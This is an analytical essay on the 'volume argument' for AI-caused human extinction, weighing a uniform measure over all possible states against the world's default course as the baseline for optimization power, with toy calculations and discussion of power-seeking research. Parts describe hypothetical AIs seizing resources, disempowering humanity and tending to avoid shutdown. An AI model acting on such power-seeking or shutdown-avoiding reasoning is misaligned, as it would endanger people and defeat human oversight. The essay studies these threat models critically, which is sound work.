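# Judging Optimized Outcomes: All Possible States or the World's Default Course as the Baseline

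## The argument from the size of outcome space and the objection to its starting point

The volume argument is one of several arguments that a powerful artificial intelligence (AI) could end human life. It starts from the fact that matter can be arranged in an enormous number of ways, very few of which include living people. A system that is very good at bringing about whichever arrangement its goal ranks highest will therefore almost surely bring about one without people, unless the goal has something to do with them. Critics reply that an arrangement picked at random has no people in it either, yet the actual world has more than eight billion, so counting arrangements may be the wrong place to start.

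A state, or outcome, is one complete arrangement of the world at a given time, and the state space is the set of all states. A human-containing state is one in which humanity is alive. Calling such states rare requires a measure, which is a rule that assigns sizes to sets of states. If the state space is finite, the simplest measure is the uniform measure, which gives each state the same weight, so the size of a set is its share of the whole space. Other measures give some states more weight than others, for example those that the world is likely to end up in. The same set can be tiny under one measure and nearly the whole space under another, and much of the disagreement about the volume argument is about which measure to use.

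### Optimization power in bits

The part of the argument about optimization takes its vocabulary from *Optimization* (2008), a blog post by Eliezer Yudkowsky, a co-founder of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) and a prominent writer on AI risk. The post opens with the biologist Richard Dawkins's remark that however many ways there are to be alive, "there are vastly more ways of being dead".

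Yudkowsky's main example is a Toyota Corolla, which has roughly 10²⁹ atoms. Almost none of the possible arrangements of those atoms is a car. Someone who tried a new random arrangement in every Planck interval (about 10⁻⁴³ seconds) would go through many ages of the universe before reaching a wagon, let alone an engine. Similarly, shuffling only the air conditioner's parts would nearly always produce a recognizable car whose air conditioning does not work. Yudkowsky calls the Corolla optimized because its designers had to hit a tiny target to get any car at all, but he does not call it optimal, since better cars are possible.

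The definition of optimization power turns the size of the target into a number. Take the state that the optimizer brought about. Collect all the states that rank at least as high in the optimizer's own order of preference, including the one achieved. Divide the size of this collection by the size of the state space. The quotient is the probability that a random draw would have turned out at least as well, and its negative base-2 logarithm is the optimization power in bits:

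$$\mathrm{OP}(x) = -\log_2 \frac{|\{y \in S : y \succeq x\}|}{|S|}$$

Here $S$ is the state space, $x$ is the state achieved, and $y \succeq x$ means that $y$ ranks at least as high as $x$. Each further bit halves the size of the target. *Towards Measures of Optimisation* (2023), a forum post that compares several measures of this kind, gives the example of an agent that gets the second best of eight outcomes. The agent has hit a target of two in eight, which is 2 bits. Twenty bits correspond to a target of about one in a million. If the state space is infinite, one has to choose a measure and integrate over it instead of counting states.

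The formula ranks outcomes by the optimizer's own preferences, so a high score does not mean the result is good. An AI that turned the solar system into paperclips would score very high if its goal ranked paperclips above everything else. The score does not measure effort either. Shane Legg, a co-founder of DeepMind, objected in a comment under Yudkowsky's post that a tiny target in a gigantic space is trivial to find if the space slopes smoothly towards it, while a bigger target in a smaller space can be practically impossible to find if the space has no such slope. A commenter on *Towards Measures of Optimisation* imagined two adjacent buttons, one that produces the best possible world and one that produces a taco. Pressing either takes the same effort, yet the scores differ vastly. These objections do little to weaken the volume argument, because it assumes an optimizer strong enough to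 get what it ranks highest.

### The argument in premises

Yudkowsky's post says only that some possible minds would steer the future into regions that are not good, and doesn't conclude that humans would go extinct. The explainer *Wouldn't AI takeover leave survivors?* briefly makes the argument for extinction. It describes a superintelligence as an optimizer that keeps pushing the world towards the state it most prefers. If that state, "like most possible configurations of atoms", has no humans in it, then human life eventually dies out. The quoted phrase is meant as a reason to expect that the preferred state would have no humans.

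1. Human-containing states are a tiny share of the state space under the uniform measure.
2. A strong enough optimizer brings about a state at or near the top of its own order of preference, whatever state the world was in before.
3. The AI's goal is an unrelated target, meaning that it carries no information about what humans want or need.
4. The states that rank highest under an unrelated target are no likelier to contain humans than states drawn at random under the uniform measure.
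5. Therefore a strong optimizer with such a goal almost surely brings about a state without humans.

Hardly anyone disputes that states containing humans are rare in this sense. Shuffling atoms at random is less likely to produce a living body than a car, and people also need air, food and a narrow range of temperatures. The optimizer's strength is assumed, since the argument is about what would happen if such a system existed, not whether one will.

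The premise about unrelated targets is much more open to doubt. Its usual support is the orthogonality thesis, which MIRI's edition of Yudkowsky's essay *AGI Ruin* states as the claim that intelligence can in principle serve any compact goal. That claim concerns which goals are possible, not how likely developers are to produce them. *Extinction Risks from AI* (Kovarik, van Merwijk and Mattsson, 2024) sets out an argument that starts from the weaker premise that attempts to specify human values will be imperfect, because concepts such as "happiness" and "being alive" are hard to ground in fundamental physics. A proxy objective, the imperfect stand-in for human preferences that an AI actually optimizes, can still carry a great deal of information about people, but the volume argument in its pure form treats it as if it carried none.

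The argument also has to turn the small share of possible states that contain humans into a probability that an AI's favourite state contains them. This requires assuming that a goal with no connection to people favours no region of the state space over any other. The fourth premise contains that assumption, and it is where the argument mainly depends on the uniform measure.

Some related arguments reach the same conclusion without counting outcomes. MIRI's essay also relies on instrumental convergence, the idea that agents with very different goals have reason to seek the same means, such as resources and control. A system that maximizes paperclips has a reason to kill people even if it does not hate them, because their atoms could become paperclips.

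Kovarik and colleagues build their argument on the same idea. They examine, without taking a side, the hypothesis that "virtually any goal specification, pursued to the extreme" would result in human extinction. According to the argument, an agent whose goal contains some error has reason to disrupt its surroundings, because it can modify or dismantle almost anything for resources. Disruption on a large enough scale kills people, who depend on their bodies and their environment. Restrictions on the agent's actions would fail if it were powerful enough, because it could work through people, build successors or remove the restrictions.

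*Humans Are Almost Never the Most Efficient Solution*, an online supplement to Yudkowsky and Nate Soares's 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, makes a more recent, related argument about efficiency. It claims that free and flourishing people are almost never the best solution to a problem unless the goal is about them. Its example is an AI that cares about symmetry. Humans are bilaterally symmetrical, but the atoms in their bodies could make more symmetrical things. Even an AI whose notion of symmetry favoured humans would do better by cloning the most symmetrical one and storing the copies using few resources than by letting the present population live as it likes.

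These arguments all depend on what an agent would have reason to do with the people and materials around it, so they could be sound even if counting possible states proved nothing.

### The objection: a random state has no humans in it either

One can accept that states containing humans are rare and still object to the volume argument, because their rarity cannot by itself show what an optimizer changes. Suppose that no AI exists and the world's next state is drawn at random from the entire state space. Humans are almost certainly gone, though no optimizer was involved. If a strong optimizer with an unrelated target replaces the random draw, the fourth premise implies that humans are exactly as likely to be gone.

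The objection has force because the world already occupies a very unusual part of the state space and, left alone, tends to stay there for a while, so its future is not a random draw from all possible states. Kovarik and colleagues acknowledge in a footnote that the present environment is already highly optimized and far from its high-entropy (disordered) default. Yudkowsky's audiences raised a related worry when they compared the rarity of cars to creationist arguments from improbability, but the point here is narrower. If the question is whether deploying an AI would kill people, the comparison has to start from a world in which they are alive.

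A defender can answer that the volume argument already allows for the starting point. The optimizer brings about its preferred state whatever state the world was in before, so the optimizer explains why the world moves, and the count of states only indicates where it is likely to end up. This answer is reasonable, but it makes the argument depend less on the rarity of human-containing states, which nobody doubts, and mostly on the claim that the optimizer overrides the starting point, which needs a separate argument.

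A random state of the world is different from the result of random actions, which leave the world roughly as it is now. *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe* (Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy, 2026) gives the example of a humanoid robot controlled by an untrained neural network. The robot moves randomly, so it would probably fall over and lie there. The paper also describes a coding agent that maintains the software of an energy grid. If the agent acted at random, it would struggle to get a single change accepted, let alone cause a disaster.

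They contrast this with a superintelligent robot that maximizes a random reward function. It would do everything in its power to reach high-scoring outcomes, which may look nothing like the present world. Under the conditions of their mathematical model, simple or random behaviour is safe and the danger comes from extraordinary competence. The paper therefore supports a conclusion close to the volume argument's, but it also shows that counting states misses this difference, because the count includes neither a starting state nor any actions. *A Definition of Catastrophic Performance* (2026), by the same three researchers, later gave each side of the contrast a formal value, one for the course of the world with no agent deployed and one for a random course unrelated to human preferences.

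### A toy world

The disagreement is easier to work through in a small invented world with 2²⁰ = 1,048,576 possible states, 1,024 of which contain living humans. An agent can reach 4,096 states from today's state, including all 1,024 with humans. If nobody deploys the agent, humans are still alive at some fixed later date with probability 0.99. Most of the figures are powers of two so that their base-2 logarithms are whole numbers. None is a real-world estimate, and the real share of states containing humans would be far smaller than 1 in 1,024.

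The probability that humans are alive in the same world depends on the baseline, even when the arithmetic is correct. If all 1,048,576 states are equally likely, the probability is about 0.1%, because humans are alive in 1,024 of them. If only the reachable states are counted, again with equal weights, it is 1,024 / 4,096, or 25%. On the course the world would take without the agent, it is 99%.

Suppose that someone deploys an AI whose goal ranks 16 states above all others. All 16 are reachable, and none contains humans. The AI brings about one of them, and everyone dies. Measured against all states, the target's share is 16 / 1,048,576 = 2⁻¹⁶, so the AI has exerted 16 bits of optimization power. Measured against the reachable states, the share is 16 / 4,096 = 2⁻⁸, which makes 8 bits. The two measures differ by 8 bits because a state drawn at random from the whole space has only a 2⁻⁸ chance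 of being reachable. The AI gets those 8 bits whatever it does, since every action it has leads to a reachable state.

The remaining comparison requires the probability that the world would have ended up in one of the 16 states anyway. Suppose this probability is 1/1,024, or 2⁻¹⁰, which gives 10 bits. This is consistent with the 99% above, because states without humans have a total probability of 1%, and these 16 account for a little under a tenth of that.

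The same method gives scores for two AIs with simpler goals. One ranks every state that contains humans equally at the top and succeeds in keeping humans alive. The other ranks every state without humans equally at the top and succeeds in bringing one about.

| Comparison | Chance that humans are alive | Bits for hitting the 16 states | Bits for keeping humans alive | Bits for ending up in any state without humans |
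|---|---|---|---|---|
| All states, equal weights | about 0.1% | 16 | 10 | 0.0014 |
| Reachable states, equal weights | 25% | 8 | 2 | 0.42 |
| The world's course without the agent | 99% | 10 | 0.014 | 6.6 |

The last column quantifies the objection. Wiping out humanity takes almost no optimization when measured against all possible states, because a random draw would produce that outcome 1,023 times out of 1,024. It takes 6.6 bits when measured against the world's default course, while keeping people alive takes almost none.

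### Three baselines

The formula for optimization power does not specify the measure, and Yudkowsky's two posts from 2008 specify it differently. *Optimization* requires a measure on the state space and adds that discrete states can simply be counted. *Measuring Optimization Power*, which Yudkowsky published about six weeks later, on 27 October 2008, repeats the count but then explains the resulting figure as an improbability relative to a prior measure of the "unoptimized probabilities", meaning the surprise of an observer who believed that no optimization processes were around. A summary from the LessWrong wiki, which the forum's 2012 rerun of the post reprints, instead considers how improbable it would be for the process's goals to be fulfilled if that particular process were absent.

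These come to very different things. Yudkowsky counts natural selection as an optimization process, so a world with no such processes would never have had people in it. A world that merely lacks one AI system has everyone in it who is alive today. *Towards Measures of Optimisation* makes the choice explicit by adding a default distribution to the set-up, which stands for an agent's beliefs about the outcome if it does not act or takes some default action. Two bits then mean that the default probability of doing this well was one in four. Written for any baseline $b$ that assigns probabilities to sets of states, the definition becomes

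$$\mathrm{OP}_b(x) = -\log_2 b(\{y \in S : y \succeq x\}).$$

Three choices of $b$ matter for the volume argument. The first, used in the argument's premises, is the uniform measure over the whole state space. The second is the default trajectory, the course the world would take if the agent were not deployed. Nobody knows that course for certain, so it enters the formula as a probability distribution over later states. The third is the set of reachable outcomes, here weighted equally. These are the states the agent could bring about from the present state with the actions it has. This third baseline depends on where the agent is. The commenter with the two buttons pointed out that a taco is easy to get in Berkeley and hard to get in a desert, although the list of all possible states is the same in both places.

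## The case for counting every state equally

A defender of the volume argument can grant that the uniform measure is a bad forecast of what the world does when left alone. On this defence, the measure describes where an agent's first choice falls in the state space if nothing about people went into that choice. The defender then has to show that ignorance about the agent's goal leads to equal weights on states, which some elementary counting does.

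### Relabelling an agent's ranking

Suppose the state space has $N$ states, $h$ of which contain humans, and an agent ranks all of them from best to worst without ties. A relabelling changes which state occupies which place in the ranking. Swapping two states, for example, gives each of them the rank that the other had. There are $N!$ relabellings in all. If a particular state $s$ comes first, the remaining $N-1$ states can fill the other places in $(N-1)!$ ways. So if every relabelling is equally likely,

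$$P(s \text{ ranks first}) = \frac{(N-1)!}{N!} = \frac{1}{N}.$$

Adding this up over the $h$ states that contain humans gives

$$P(\text{the first-ranked state contains humans}) = \frac{h}{N},$$

which is their share of the space under the uniform measure. In the toy world it is about 0.1%. The fourth premise of the volume argument, that an unrelated target favours no region of the state space, now follows from an assumption about goals.

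*Parametrically Retargetable Decision-Makers Tend To Seek Power* (Turner and Tadepalli, 2022) gives a small example based on the video game Pac-Man, in which the player dies to a ghost, eats a cherry or eats an apple. Assigning the utilities 10, 5 and 0 to these outcomes in every possible order produces six utility functions. Death scores highest in two of them and a fruit in the other four. Turner and Tadepalli call such a set of relabelled variants an orbit, a term from *Optimal Policies Tend to Seek Power* (2019), an earlier paper led by Turner. That paper describes the variants as "voting" on which of two positions gives an agent more power. Both papers mainly concern the options open to an agent within an environment, but the counting is the same.

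The philosopher Christian Tarsney's *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?* (2025) states the assumption more generally. To model complete ignorance of an agent's final goals, Tarsney calls a utility function "randomly generated" if it comes from a probability distribution that meets certain conditions. The main condition is symmetry, which means that any assignment of utilities to outcomes is exactly as likely as the same utilities shuffled among the outcomes. The distribution must also give some probability to every region of possible utility functions, but none to functions that value all outcomes equally, because a system with such a function effectively has no goals. Tarsney does not assume that the utilities of different outcomes are independent or spread evenly between 0 and 1, and the derivation above needs only symmetry and the absence of ties.

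### What the derivation answers and what it adds

The derivation confirms the basic objection that the agent's first choice is no more likely to contain humans than a random draw. But the decision is whether to deploy the agent, not whether to replace the world with a random draw. In the toy world, the probability that people are alive at the later date is 0.99 without deployment and about 0.001 with it, so deployment accounts for the whole difference. The defender takes the 0.99 from the world's default course and uses the uniform measure only for the 0.001.

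This is a good answer to the objection as stated, but it makes several assumptions. The calculation gives the same result for every place in the ranking. The chance that the state contains humans is $h/N$ whether it is ranked first, 500th or last, so an agent that always brought about its 500th choice would be as deadly as one that always got its first. The optimizer's strength therefore matters only because it makes the outcome depend on the ranking instead of the present state of the world. This requires an agent that can reach any state. The same derivation limited to the states the agent can reach gives 25% in the toy world.

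The argument also depends on how many states tie for best. Suppose the agent cares about a single yes-or-no question, and a random half of the states in the toy world satisfy it completely. This half will include about 512 of the 1,024 states that contain humans, and the chance that it includes none is below 2⁻¹⁰²⁴. Such an agent can get everything it wants with people alive. Whether it leaves them alive depends on how it pursues the goal and which satisfactory states are easiest to reach, and the ranking determines neither. The volume argument therefore best suits an agent that cares about the whole arrangement of the world, or one whose goal can always be satisfied further, such as a paperclip maximizer.

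The agent must also care only about outcomes. Tarsney points out that an AI might be averse to certain kinds of action, such as seizing power, and might avoid them even when doing so sets back its other aims. Tarsney tentatively answers that someone who knows nothing about the agent's preferences should think such an aversion no more likely than an attraction. That may be right for total ignorance, but it means the prediction for any particular agent is no longer close to certain.

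Finally, Thorstad (2026), in *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, questions the symmetry itself, doubting that relabellings tell us much about how an agent will behave or how easily it could have turned out otherwise. Thorstad's example is someone who could help an old lady across the street or rob her, and who values these outcomes at 1 and −100. We can add blackmailing her at −150 and murdering her at −500. Only 6 of the 24 relabellings of these four values put helping first, and each further crime we add lowers that share. It would be absurd to conclude that the person had a three in four chance of growing up to prefer a crime, or that listing more crimes raises that chance. People learn their values in ways that connect those values to what the outcomes are like, and relabelling ignores this.

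The example is an objection to treating an AI's goal as an unrelated target, not to the arithmetic. A defender who has assumed an unrelated target can reply that the old lady's helper doesn't have one. Tarsney, who defends a limited form of the claim that agents with most goals seek power, also says that the paper doesn't show that the goals of real AI systems will be close to randomly generated. There is a large, separate dispute about how far training brings an AI's goals towards human ones.

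### A constitution drawn at random

A thought experiment from an online discussion is meant to make the symmetry assumption intuitive. A magically powerful AI decides to give humanity a new constitution, have smaller AIs enforce it perfectly, and then leave for other galaxies. Because it considers a random choice the fairest, it generates every combination of 10,000 English words, discards those that make no sense or could not pass for a constitution, and uses a quantum random number generator to pick one of the rest. The commenter who proposed this expected that a citizen of Earth would not feel very optimistic just before the announcement, and argued that if a random outcome is likely to be bad, then most outcomes are bad.

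Others replied that "random" only means that the result comes from some probability distribution, which need not be uniform. "Most" and "most likely" coincide if every candidate has the same chance, but the people who build AI systems have aims and work under constraints, so there is no reason to expect equal chances. The first commenter answered that chance would still affect the result through the choice of training texts, rough heuristics and bugs. Calculators from different companies all give 4 for 2 + 2 because their makers know how to build a calculator, but nobody yet knows how to build a friendly AI.

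I think the replies are more convincing, because not knowing what a process will produce is different from knowing that it produces everything equally often. The thought experiment itself departs from equal weights when the AI throws out the gibberish. If all strings of 10,000 words had equal weight, the constitution would almost certainly be meaningless and unenforceable. The gloomy prospect comes from drawing uniformly from the meaningful constitutions, a tiny fraction of those strings. If the AI also threw out every text that no real assembly would have considered, it would change the weights again, and the prospect would improve a good deal.

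### An AI's favourite things

Yudkowsky and Soares argued in 2025 that, of all the things a superintelligence could create, human beings would not be its favourites. Chapter 5 of their book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* is titled "Its Favorite Things", according to the online companion *Resources for Chapter 5*. In a passage from the book reproduced in *IABIED Book Review*, they write that a sufficiently alien intelligence "would most prefer" a bleak universe without people. Such an AI would want matter and energy to go to its own strange ends. They compare this with humans, who in their own ideal worlds would spend resources on people leading fun lives, not on ensuring that every house contained a large prime number of pebbles.

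The core of this argument doesn't require a measure over states. If every state with people in it has an alternative that makes better use of the same atoms and energy by the AI's standards, then no state with people can rank first in the AI's preferences. This is true whether such states make up a thousandth of the state space or nine tenths of it.

*Humans Are Almost Never the Most Efficient Solution*, one of the book's online supplements, uses farm animals to show what can happen to creatures that serve a purpose without being the best possible means to it. Hens still exist because humanity has no more efficient way to make eggs, but egg producers keep many of them in miserable conditions because that is cheap. Breeders replaced the hens of a thousand years ago, which laid more slowly. Cattle may eventually fare worse, since several start-ups are trying to make beef without cows. The argument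 from ranking thus covers both futures in which an AI keeps some humans and futures in which it keeps none.

The argument holds only if the AI's goal still has a use for the matter that people occupy, however much matter the AI already controls, and if the AI places no value on people for their own sake. Yudkowsky and Soares defend the second condition by counting kinds of caring rather than states. In *Won't AIs care at least a little about humans?*, another online supplement to the book, they consider an AI with millions or billions of preferences, one of which is for "free people getting what they want". It might spend a billionth of the universe's resources on that preference. Even this could go wrong, they argue. The AI could grant every wish until somebody wished for humanity's destruction, or it could decide that all life forms count nearly equally as people and build a paradise for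 nematodes, the most numerous animals. They conclude that caring about humans in the right way is "a small, narrow target".

This argument does not depend on the share of atomic arrangements that contain people. Several of the bad cases include living humans, so the target is narrower than survival. But a target can only be narrow by some measure, and a list of ways to miss it does not provide one. *IABIED Book Review* compares the situation to a lottery, where someone with no idea of the winning number can still be very confident of not winning. That confidence is justified because lottery organizers deliberately give every ticket the same chance, whereas it is in dispute whether an AI's possible goals are equally likely.

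### Merging and splitting states

The relabelling derivation takes a list of states as given, and its answer depends on how that list divides up the possibilities. Suppose a planet has four possible states: inhabited by humans, all desert, all ocean and all ice. One state in four contains humans. If we merge the lifeless states because their differences seem unimportant, the proportion becomes one in two. If we instead split the inhabited state according to which of ten street lamps are on, there are 2¹⁰ = 1,024 inhabited states and three lifeless ones. Splitting the lifeless states according to which of two sides each of ten boulders lies on would make lifeless states far outnumber inhabited ones.

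| List of states | With humans | Without humans | Share with humans |
|---|---|---|---|
| The original four | 1 | 3 | 25% |
| Lifeless states merged | 1 | 1 | 50% |
| Inhabited state split by ten lamps | 1,024 | 3 | 99.7% |
| Lifeless states split by ten boulders | 1 | 3,072 | 0.03% |

Every row describes the same planet and the same agent, whose goal we know nothing about. The symmetry assumption can hold for at most one of these lists. If each of the original four states has a one in four chance of ranking first, the merged lifeless state has a three in four chance, so the two entries on the shorter list are not interchangeable. Splitting every state into the same number of finer states would have kept the share at 25%, but a state without street lamps can't be split by lamp settings.

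Thorstad makes a similar move against the argument in *Optimal Policies Tend to Seek Power*. In a simple environment from that paper, an agent can enter one of two rooms, each with several further states, or enter a shutdown state and stay there permanently. Because the rooms offer more states, entering one is optimal under most relabellings of any reward function, and the paper concludes that agents tend to avoid shutdown. Thorstad replaces the shutdown state with "Dreamland", a large network of states that the agent can move around in freely but never leave, and where it does only harmless things such as counting sheep. If Dreamland is big enough, going there is optimal under most relabellings.

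Accepting this result would mean that we could make AIs safer by teaching them about Dreamland. The more natural response is that a sophisticated agent would see that the sheep-counting states are much alike and value them about equally. Thorstad is sympathetic to this response but observes that it gives up the style of argument that made shutdown look unattractive. If a thousand similar states can count as one, we learn little from the number of states until we know which differences the agent cares about. The volume argument has the same problem, because two lifeless arrangements that differ by one displaced atom count as two states, and few goals would distinguish between them.

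### The principle of indifference

All of these counts rely on the principle of indifference. In the economist John Maynard Keynes's version, alternatives are equally probable relative to our knowledge if we know of no reason to expect one rather than another. The principle works well for dice, but *HPS 0628 Paradox*, a set of University of Pittsburgh course notes, shows how it fails when the alternatives are less clear. If we know nothing about an object's colour, it is either red or not red, so the probability of red is one half. By the same reasoning, black and blue each have a probability of one half. The three probabilities add up to 3/2, but the probabilities of mutually exclusive colours can't total more than 1. We could try to fix this by using the finest division into alternatives, but there may not be one, because colours shade into each other continuously.

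The French mathematician Joseph Bertrand published the best-known difficulty of this kind in 1888. He asked how likely a random chord of a circle is to be longer than a side of an equilateral triangle whose corners lie on the circle.

Three methods of choosing a chord at random each treat their alternatives equally but give different answers. The first fixes one end of the chord at a corner of the triangle and chooses the other end at random on the circumference. The chord is longer than the triangle's side if the second end falls on the arc between the other two corners, which is a third of the circumference, so the probability is 1/3. The second method chooses a point at random along a radius and draws the chord through it at a right angle to the radius. The chord is longer if the point lies in the inner half of the radius, so the probability is 1/2. The third chooses the chord's midpoint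 at random inside the circle. The chord is longer if the midpoint falls within a concentric circle of half the radius, which has a quarter of the area, so the probability is 1/4.

*What makes a probability question well defined part II* explains how the physicist E. T. Jaynes tried to rescue the principle: the question doesn't specify the circle's size or position, so the answer should stay the same if the circle shrinks or moves. Of the three methods, only the one that gives 1/2 passes this test. Shackel, in *Bertrand’s Paradox and the Principle of Indifference*, replies that Jaynes has replaced the original problem with a more restricted one, and concludes that the paradox still refutes the principle in its general form. For the volume argument, the useful part of Jaynes's idea is that a symmetry can select a measure if the problem has that symmetry. The relabelling assumption is also a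 symmetry, but it only makes sense once there is a list of states to relabel.

Counting alternatives equally is harder still when they form an infinite list, numbered 1, 2, 3 and so on. Their probabilities must add up to 1, but the total is infinite if they all have the same positive probability and zero if they all have probability zero, so no uniform distribution over them exists. This relies on countable additivity, the rule that the probabilities of an infinite sequence of mutually exclusive events add up to the probability that one of them happens. Shackel mentions that the statistician Bruno de Finetti saw no real justification for the rule, but giving it up is a drastic step. Taking the share among the first $n$ alternatives and letting $n$ grow doesn't help, because the result depends on the order. If only every thousandth state on the list contains humans, the share settles at 0.1%.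 But there are infinitely many states of both kinds, so the same list can be reordered to alternate between them, and then the share settles at 50%. Whether the physical world has infinitely many states is an open question, but the goals that one can write down do form an infinite list, so the problem affects Yudkowsky and Soares's "narrow target" even if the state space is finite.

*Counting arguments in AI safety*, a forum post, applies Bertrand's paradox directly to AI. It compares talk of "the space of goals" to a Mercator map, on which Greenland looks almost as large as Africa. Describing future minds by their goals projects something complicated onto something simpler, which can badly distort the sizes of regions.

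I think the best reply came from a commenter under the post. We may be unsure which measure is right, but almost every candidate gives friendly goals a tiny share unless somebody builds very specific information into it. The commenter's example is an enormous neural network and all the values its weights could take at a fixed numerical precision. The list is finite, and nobody chose it to suit a conclusion. Some settings would presumably produce a superintelligence, and only a vanishing fraction of those would be friendly. Bertrand's answers differ by a factor of two at most. If all sensible measures gave friendly goals a share below one in a million, the differences between the measures would hardly matter.

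The post's author replied that only a tiny fraction of the DNA sequences that would produce an organism at least as intelligent as a mouse would produce one with legs. Yet legs are common among intelligent animals because evolution selects for them. The commenter is right that friendliness is very unlikely to appear without something that causes it. But anything people make, including a working car, is a tiny fraction of the possibilities, and we cannot tell from the size of the fraction whether the cause is present.

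### The measure that physics supplies

Physics has a way to measure collections of states that depends much less on anyone's choice of list. Classical mechanics describes a system of $n$ particles by $6n$ numbers, three for the position of each particle and three for its momentum. Each complete set of numbers is a point in phase space, and a collection of states has a volume there. According to Liouville's theorem, this volume does not change as the states evolve under the laws of motion. It also stays the same if we switch to another standard set of coordinates. Quantum mechanics allows only finitely many distinct states for a system of limited size and energy, so they can be counted, and the count does not depend on which features of the world interest us.

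Under this measure, nearly all states are in equilibrium. The standard example, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Philosophy of Statistical Mechanics* also uses, is a gas confined to the left half of a container by a wall. When someone removes the wall, the gas spreads until it fills the container evenly. The laws of motion allow it to gather on the left again, but each molecule is on the left in only half of the available phase space, so all n molecules are there together in a fraction 2⁻ⁿ of it. For 100 molecules, this is about one part in 10³⁰. The entropy of a condition such as "evenly spread" is the logarithm of its volume in phase space, so the arithmetic that defines optimization power also gives a gas's distance from equilibrium. When all 100 molecules are in the left half, the gas's entropy is 100 bits below its equilibrium value.

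A living body needs food with energy to release and surroundings that can absorb its waste heat. At equilibrium, which is the typical state of matter, the temperature is the same everywhere and no energy is available to do anything, so nothing can live. Gravity complicates the picture because it lets matter gain entropy by clumping together, but clumped matter at equilibrium is no more hospitable. The first premise of the volume argument therefore holds under a measure that nobody devised to support it.

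The actual world is nevertheless full of differences, because it began in a state of extremely low entropy and has not had time to reach equilibrium. Matter in the early universe was spread very smoothly, which is highly untypical for matter under gravity, and it has been clumping into galaxies and stars ever since. This clumping gave us a hot sun in a cold sky. The earth receives energy from the sun as visible light and sends about the same amount back into space as infrared, in roughly twenty photons for every one that arrived. The outgoing radiation carries away far more entropy than the incoming light brought, which makes possible everything that plants and animals do. In *Optimization*, Yudkowsky agrees with creationists that shaking a box of atoms would not yield a rabbit. Natural selection produced rabbits by retaining useful chance mutations over a few billion years, and sunlight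 powered nearly all of that process.

Volume alone would never have predicted any of this, and it gives even worse results for the past. The laws of motion work equally well in both directions of time. Someone who sees a half-melted ice cube in a glass and reasons only from the volume of states compatible with that sight will correctly predict that the ice will melt. But the same reasoning implies that a few minutes earlier the glass most probably held lukewarm water, from which the ice formed by a fluke. To avoid this conclusion, physicists and philosophers add the assumption that the universe started with very low entropy, which many of them call the past hypothesis. They then weigh by volume only the states compatible with that beginning and with what they know of the present, rather than all of phase space, and work out how those states develop.

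Even when used correctly, volume is a better guide to the direction in which an isolated system develops than to its speed. The gas spreads through its container quickly, but the sun has enough hydrogen for about another five billion years. Hydrogen and oxygen can stay mixed in a flask at room temperature for years, even though forming water would raise the total entropy by releasing heat into the surroundings. A spark makes them react instantly. So living things could survive for a very long time even though they are rare in phase space. A defender of the volume argument could reply that a superintelligence would trigger rapid change, as a spark does in the flask.

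But that would be a different argument, because an optimizer does not take the world to equilibrium unless equilibrium is its goal. Suppose we apply the relabelling derivation to the states of physics, so that regions of phase space with equal volume are equally likely to contain the state the AI ranks highest. That state is then almost certainly an equilibrium state. It has no humans in it, as the volume argument predicts, but it also has no paperclips, factories or AI. Nobody who worries about superintelligence expects it to aim for such a state. The goals that Yudkowsky and Soares describe rank highly ordered states first, and by this measure a solar system full of paperclips is also extremely rare. A defender could count only ordered states, but would then have to decide, without an answer from physics, which kinds of order count and how finely to divide them.

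## The case for measuring departure from the default trajectory

A default distribution avoids the question of which states to list and how finely to divide them, because its weights come from a forecast of what the world would do without the optimizer. Suppose the forecast for the planet with four possible states gives a 0.99 probability that people will still live there in a century. Splitting the inhabited state by the settings of ten street lamps produces 1,024 finer states, but their probabilities still add up to 0.99. Splitting the lifeless states by their boulders likewise leaves their total at 0.01. The inhabited share, which ranged from 0.03% to 99.7% depending on how the states were listed, is now 99% for every list.

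A commenter on *Towards Measures of Optimisation* used an extreme example to show why a measure needs such a forecast. In the example, one possible outcome is that the laws of physics continue to hold, and a vast number of others are different ways for them to break. If every outcome counts equally, anything that ranks the first one highest scores as a superb optimizer, even if it does nothing. If the forecast gives that outcome a probability close to 1, the score is close to zero bits. The volume argument is open to the same objection, since nearly all the arrangements it counts are ones the world was not about to enter by itself.

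### Bits relative to a default

With a default distribution, a score of $k$ bits means that a result at least as good had a probability of $2^{-k}$ without the optimizer. Another participant in the same discussion imagined building a robot that tidies rooms. The builder thinks the room has a 1/2,048 probability of being tidy without the robot, so the robot scores 11 bits by tidying it. If the builder had put the probability at 1/4,096, the score would have been 12 bits. At a probability of zero, the score would be infinite, so the forecast must give every outcome a nonzero probability.

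Some participants found it odd that the score should depend on anyone's beliefs. The relevant forecast is of the room without the robot, so the robot still has optimization power even for somebody who understands it perfectly and expects it to leave the room tidy. For readers who dislike reasoning about worlds that never existed, the robot's inventor suggested a controlled experiment in which the same messy room is set up twice, with the robot present only once, and the results are compared.

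The number of bits does not determine the probability that an optimizer was at work. Yudkowsky presented highly optimized events as strong evidence for optimization processes, but a commenter on *Measuring Optimization Power* pointed out a gap in this argument. If we know that any optimizer in the area would achieve at least 100 bits, a result of 10 bits is evidence against an optimizer, even though a result that good would occur by chance only once in 1,024 tries. This matters for detecting unknown optimizers but not for deciding whether to deploy an AI, where we already know which system we are judging.

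A more basic objection in the discussion of *Towards Measures of Optimisation* is that figuring out the default distribution is "the entire problem". Getting a bottle of water is trivial if it is within reach and extremely hard if one has to assemble it from matter in thermal equilibrium. To assign the right default probability to having a bottle in each case, we must already know what makes some tasks harder than others, which is close to what we hoped to learn from the measure. This seems right as an objection to a general theory of optimization. It has less force when we ask what deploying a particular AI would change, because the default is then how the world would go without that AI, though that can be hard to specify exactly.

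*Some Problems with Ordinal Optimization Frame*, a forum post from 2024, describes how to obtain the distribution if the workings of the environment are known. It pairs the environment with a reference agent, which may be one that never interferes. If $p_t(s)$ is the probability of state $s$ at time $t$, and $P_\emptyset(s,s')$ is the probability that the environment moves from $s$ to $s'$ without interference, then

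$$p_{t+1}(s') = \sum_s p_t(s)\,P_\emptyset(s,s').$$

If we start from what we know about the present and repeat this step, we get a default distribution for every later time. The baseline therefore changes over time, unlike a uniform measure on a fixed list of states.

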